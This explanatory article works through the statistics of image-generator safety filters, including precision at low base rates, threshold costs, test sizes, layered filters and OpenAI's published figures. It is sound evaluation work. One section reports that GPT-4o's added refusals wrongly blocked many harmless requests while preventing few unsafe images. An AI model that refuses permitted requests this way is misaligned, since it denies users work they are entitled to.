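
If the false positive rate rises to 5%, the filter wrongly blocks 49,750 images and its precision drops to 9%. Improving recall hardly helps, because even a filter that caught all 5,000 harmful images would have a precision of only 33% with a false positive rate of 1%. To reach a precision of 90%, the filter in the table could wrongly block only about one in 1,900 harmless images.

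A company can easily overlook this if half of its test images are harmful, because the same filter has a precision of 99% on such a test.

The base rate also differs between parts of one service. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, set up accounts in three countries and used a Google model to classify the videos they received. When the accounts searched for words related to harm, 35% to 56% of the results were harmful, compared with 9% to 44% of the videos they received when they only scrolled. These shares are rough because the model agreed only moderately with human raters. The study covered videos that people had posted, but requests to an image generator probably vary in a similar way. On a stream where 10% of the images are harmful, the example filter, unchanged, would have a precision of 91%.

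All these counts grow with the number of images a service handles. OpenAI says people create 4 billion images a week with its products, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI's new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). At the invented rates, the filter would miss about 140,000 harmful images a day and wrongly block 5.7 million harmless ones.

### What a lower threshold costs

The next table shows what the example filter might do at four thresholds on the same million images. The recall and false positive rates are invented.

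| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful images missed | Harmless images blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 995 |
| 0.7 | 95% | 1% | 250 | 9,950 |
| 0.4 | 99% | 6% | 50 | 59,700 |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 20% | 5 | 199,000 |

Each step down the table prevents fewer misses and causes more wrongful blocks. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 adds about 12 wrongful blocks for each miss it prevents. The next step adds about 250 per miss prevented, and the last adds about 3,100.

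A company can choose a threshold from the table by deciding how many wrongful blocks it would accept to prevent one miss. For mild innuendo, it might accept five, because a risqué joke does little harm and blocking a harmless picture annoys someone. It should then stay at 0.9 or perhaps not filter innuendo at all. For gore, it might accept 100 and choose 0.7. For child abuse imagery, it might accept 10,000, which justifies even the lowest threshold listed.

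This assumes that all three harms are equally common. If only 10 images in a million showed child abuse, lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 would prevent about one miss every eleven days and wrongly block 140,000 more images every day, or more than 1.5 million wrongful blocks for each miss prevented. Few companies would accept this for every image. They can instead use the low threshold only for images that appear to show a child, much as Stable Diffusion's checker does. If 2% of images show children and the service can reliably tell which ones, the lower threshold would wrongly block only 2,800 more images a day.

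Setting a separate threshold for each harm requires a score for each one. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free moderation model that returns a separate score for each category, so a developer can be strict about one and lenient about another.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a deliberately cautious setting. When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o, it didn't let users edit realistic pictures of children. It used a classifier to sort uploaded images into realistic children, realistic adults and neither, and tuned it to label doubtful cases as children. On a test of nearly 4,000 images, the classifier's recall for children was 97% and its precision 80%. It missed about 33 of the 1,113 images of children and wrongly labelled about 270 other images as children. Its recall for adults was only 78%, so young-looking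 adults could well have been unable to edit photos of themselves.

More than a quarter of those test images showed children. If 5% of real uploads did, the same error rates would give a precision of only about 35%.

The right threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. After a confirmed match between an uploaded image and known child abuse material, OpenAI rejects the image, reports it to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and bans the account. Wrongly reporting an innocent person harms them far more than wrongly blocking their image. A service can therefore block images at a low score but report someone only after a confirmed match or a human check.

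### What a test without misses can prove

A company that claims to miss less than 0.1% of some kind of image needs a surprisingly large test to support the claim. If the true miss rate is p, the chance that a filter catches all n harmful images in a test is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible, we can set this chance to 5% and solve for p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

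p ≈ 3 / n

If a filter catches all n harmful images in a test, its miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A perfect result on 100 harmful images therefore only shows that the filter misses less than about 3%, and a claim of under 0.1% needs about 3,000 images without a miss. If the filter misses one, the same claim needs about 4,750 images.

These have to be separate images that represent what the service produces. Three thousand variations on ten pictures are closer to ten tests than to 3,000. A random sample would avoid this problem, but if 0.5% of all images are harmful, people would have to review about 600,000 images to find 3,000 harmful ones. The labels also have to be extremely accurate. If raters mislabel one image in a hundred, their mistakes are ten times as common as the misses the company wants to rule out.

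A test that finds no unsafe images is weak evidence of safety if it used few prompts. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.5, the main model showed no unsafe images in response to prompts about extremism, but the published percentages for this category fit a test of only 39 prompts, or a multiple of 39. If there were 39, the true rate could be as high as 7%. The result is even weaker evidence about the filters, because the generator made safe images for 33 of the 39 prompts, leaving the filters only six unsafe images to catch. A filter that misses 39% of such images would still catch all six about 5% of the time.

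### Twenty requests instead of one

A miss rate applies to one request, and people can make many. If a filter misses 5% of harmful requests and someone makes 20, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The calculation assumes that each request is independent. At the other extreme, the filter might always miss the same 5% of subjects and always catch the rest. Repeating a request would then leave the chance at 5%. A real image filter is probably somewhere in between, because the generator makes a different picture each time but the subject is the same.

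A service can reduce this risk by looking at accounts as well as single requests. If it suspends an account after three blocked requests, the harmful user succeeds only if the filter misses one of the first three, a 14% chance. But harmless users get blocked too. With a false positive rate of 1%, someone who makes 100 innocent pictures has about an 8% chance of at least three wrongful blocks, so automatic suspension would suspend many of the service's most active customers. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a more careful version for biological risks. Models look for signs of misuse, human reviewers help with monitoring and enforcement, and the company suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse.

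### When two filters miss the same image

Adding a second filter can reduce misses a lot or hardly at all. Suppose a service blocks an image if either of two filters flags it, and the first filter misses 10% of harmful images while the second misses 5%. Of 5,000 harmful images, the first filter misses 500. If the second filter's errors are unrelated to the first's, it misses 5% of those 500, so 25 images, or 0.5% of the original 5,000, get past both.

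But both filters may tend to miss the same images. In the worst case, all 250 images that the second filter misses are among the 500 that the first filter misses. The combined miss rate is then 5%, and using the first filter as well as the second catches no additional harmful images.

A second filter adds wrongful blocks unless it makes only the same ones as the first. If each filter wrongly blocks 1% of the 995,000 harmless images, the two together block up to 19,900 of them, or about 19,800 if their errors are independent. How much the second filter reduces misses depends on how different it is from the first.

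We can check this on a real pair of filters, a prompt check and an image check, using OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0. The table covers only images that an automated grader judged to violate the policy.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the image check | 12.7% | 23.1% |
| Missed by the prompt check | 22.8% | 52.2% |
| Missed by both, if errors were independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |
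| Missed by both, as measured | 3.9% | 12.5% |

The measured rates are fairly close to what independent errors would give, and far from the worst cases of 12.7% and 23.1%. This is plausible because the prompt check uses the words, while the image check can also use the picture. Two image classifiers built on the same CLIP embeddings would probably make more of the same mistakes.

The true overlap may be larger than the table shows, because the table omits any image that the grader mistakenly marked as acceptable. If the grader and the filters miss some of the same kinds of images, the ones they all miss aren't counted.

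A service can also block an image only when both filters flag it. This reduces wrongful blocks but adds misses. Services often do this when the second filter is slow or expensive, so that it runs only on images the first one flagged. In the example day, the first filter flags 14,700 images, or 1.5% of the total. Suppose the second filter is a large vision-language model that confirms 95% of the harmful images among these and clears 90% of the harmless ones. Wrongful blocks fall from 9,950 to 995 and precision rises from 32% to 82%, but misses rise from 250 to about 490.

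### Figures for whole systems

For users, the error rates of the whole system matter more than those of any one filter. OpenAI's 2025 addendum is especially useful because it reports both unsafe outputs and wrongful refusals, for three sets of prompts. In the table, "filters" means the prompt and image checks, and "chat model" means GPT-4o could also refuse a request.

| Prompts | System | Unsafe output | Wrongful refusals |
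|---|---|---|---|
| From outside testers | Filters | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| | Filters and chat model | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Generated automatically | Filters | 3.1% | 10.1% |
| | Filters and chat model | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | Filters | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| | Filters and chat model | 6.8% | 0.7% |

In the first two sets, the chat model prevented a few unsafe images by refusing requests, but it wrongly refused many more. In the third set, its refusals had little effect on either count, and the wrongful refusal rate of 0.7% is probably closer to what ordinary users experienced.

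Oddly, the realistic prompts led to more unsafe output than the hostile ones. OpenAI chose the realistic prompts from across its safety categories but doesn't say how many asked for something forbidden, so we can't treat the 6.8% as the share of everyday pictures that broke the policy.

The chat model's refusals also raised the rate of wrongful refusals less for some kinds of content than for others. On the outside testers' prompts about erotic content, the rate rose from 8.8% to 11.6%, compared with a rise from 5.9% to 14.4% overall. The company could in principle have kept the chat model's refusals for erotic content and dropped them where they did more harm than good.

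The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 report figures for unsafe images but not for wrongful refusals. The latest figures, for Images 2.6, come from the news site Arab 48. Its article *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's November card and doesn't mention a wrongful refusal rate either. Each model has a detailed version, Sunburst, and a fast version, Flare.

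| Model | Test published | Hostile prompts that led to an unsafe image |
|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0, standard mode | April 2026 | 0.87% |
| Images 2.0, tested again | September 2026 | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | September 2026 | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | September 2026 | 1.41% |
| Images 2.6 Sunburst | November 2026 | 1.72% |
| Images 2.6 Flare | November 2026 | 2.14% |

Results in this table are comparable only within the same test, so the rows don't form a trend. Images 2.0 appears twice with very different results, so the test, the grading or the filters must have changed between April and September. In September, Images 2.5 did slightly better than Images 2.0, but the difference in unsafe images wasn't statistically significant. In November, OpenAI compared Images 2.6 with 2.5 and again found no significant overall difference.

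The totals also depend on both how often the generator produces unsafe images and how many of those the filters stop. For Images 2.5 Sunburst, about 90% of the sexual prompts led to an unsafe image, and the filters stopped 99% of those images. Only 13% of the prompts about wrongdoing led to an unsafe image, but the filters stopped 78% of those images. The filters were therefore much weaker on wrongdoing, and the overall rate stayed low because the generator seldom produced such images.

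Buyers of classifiers for child abuse imagery may have even less information about how well the products work. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for images that aren't on any list yet, and argues that their makers have little incentive to publish rigorous analyses. It suggests that the makers could report results separately for photographs and AI-generated images. OpenAI, however, has published a model card for a classifier of its own on its *Deployment safety* page.

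Outside tests of other companies' generators also tend to count only one kind of error. Zhu and colleagues found that 11 generators refused very few requests for harmful documents and diagrams, but their refusal rate on those requests doesn't show how often they refuse harmless ones.

### Harmless prompts for measuring refusals

To measure wrongful refusals, a company needs harmless prompts on many subjects. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tests how well image generators depict things from less familiar cultures, but its collection could also be used for this purpose. It covers 300 cultural items from 64 countries, with 50 each for food, art, fashion, architecture, celebrations and people.

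A company could use equal groups like these to compare refusals by subject. Many rules, such as those on nudity and real individuals, apply to pictures of people but not to pictures of buildings, and each rule can wrongly block some requests. A service might therefore refuse harmless requests for pictures of people more often than for pictures of buildings.

An average over all six groups would hide such a difference. A test on hostile prompts would also hide it, because those prompts don't include requests for pictures of a traditional costume or a wedding guest.

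A filter test would count a harmless request as correctly allowed even if the generator didn't draw what the user asked for. For example, when Rege and colleagues prompted OpenAI's older generator DALL-E 3 for a "jebena, from Ethiopia", a type of pottery, it produced images that didn't resemble pottery.

OpenAI and other developers could run the same harmless prompts through each new version of a generator and publish the refusal rate next to the rate of unsafe images.

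### Human review and appeals

Human reviewers can correct some of a filter's mistakes, but they can't check every image. If a reviewer needs ten seconds per image, checking the 14,700 images that the filter blocks in the example day takes 41 hours. At 4 billion images a week, the same review would take nearly 3,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day, and users would still have to wait for a decision.

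So the company has to choose which images people review. One way is to rank them by score. Google's Content Safety API, a tool for finding child abuse material, gives each image or video a review priority, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*. Ranking suits harms where reviewers should see the worst cases first. To correct borderline decisions, it makes more sense to review images just above and below the threshold, where the classifier's score is least informative.

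Appeals reveal mistakes that a ranking would put last, such as a harmless picture with a score of 0.98. But a user who got a harmful picture won't appeal, so appeals reveal only wrongful blocks, and only those that users care enough to complain about. If 2% of the 9,950 wrongly blocked users appeal, the company hears about 199 mistakes and might believe the filter is almost perfect. An appeal also helps only if somebody reads it, and nobody did before Meta closed the appeal over the Indian woman's picture.

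Random samples give a better estimate. Reviewing 1,000 randomly chosen blocked images would measure the filter's precision of 32% to within about three percentage points. Misses are much harder to find this way, because only about one in 3,900 allowed images is harmful. A random sample of 1,000 allowed images would contain no harmful images about 78% of the time. The company can sample more heavily from allowed images with fairly high scores and adjust for this afterwards, but it still needs to review some low-scoring images to find the harmful ones to which the classifier gives low scores.

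### Testing again when the generator changes

A threshold that works well for one generator may be wrong for another. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, both checks missed a much larger share of the violations in thinking mode than in standard mode, perhaps because the violations that remained in thinking mode were subtler. Measuring the filters only in standard mode would have greatly overestimated their recall in thinking mode.

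After changing its image generator, the company can reuse its old test prompts but must label the new images. Comparing results prompt by prompt makes the test more sensitive. OpenAI did this for Images 2.5 with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where the two versions had different outcomes. Suppose 20 prompts led to an unsafe image only with the old version and 30 only with the new one. If the two versions were equally safe, each of these 50 prompts would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 20% of the time. The ten extra unsafe images are therefore weak evidence that the new version is worse, but a test of this size can easily miss a small change, so the result is also weak evidence that the new version is just as safe.

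Some changes require new test material. Images 2.6 can make animated GIFs, and according to Arab 48, OpenAI's card warns that the movement or order of frames can create a violation even when each frame would be acceptable by itself. OpenAI added special restrictions for GIFs, some stricter than those for still images, and acknowledged that violations involving motion remain hard to detect. Testing a filter on still images doesn't measure how often it misses these violations.
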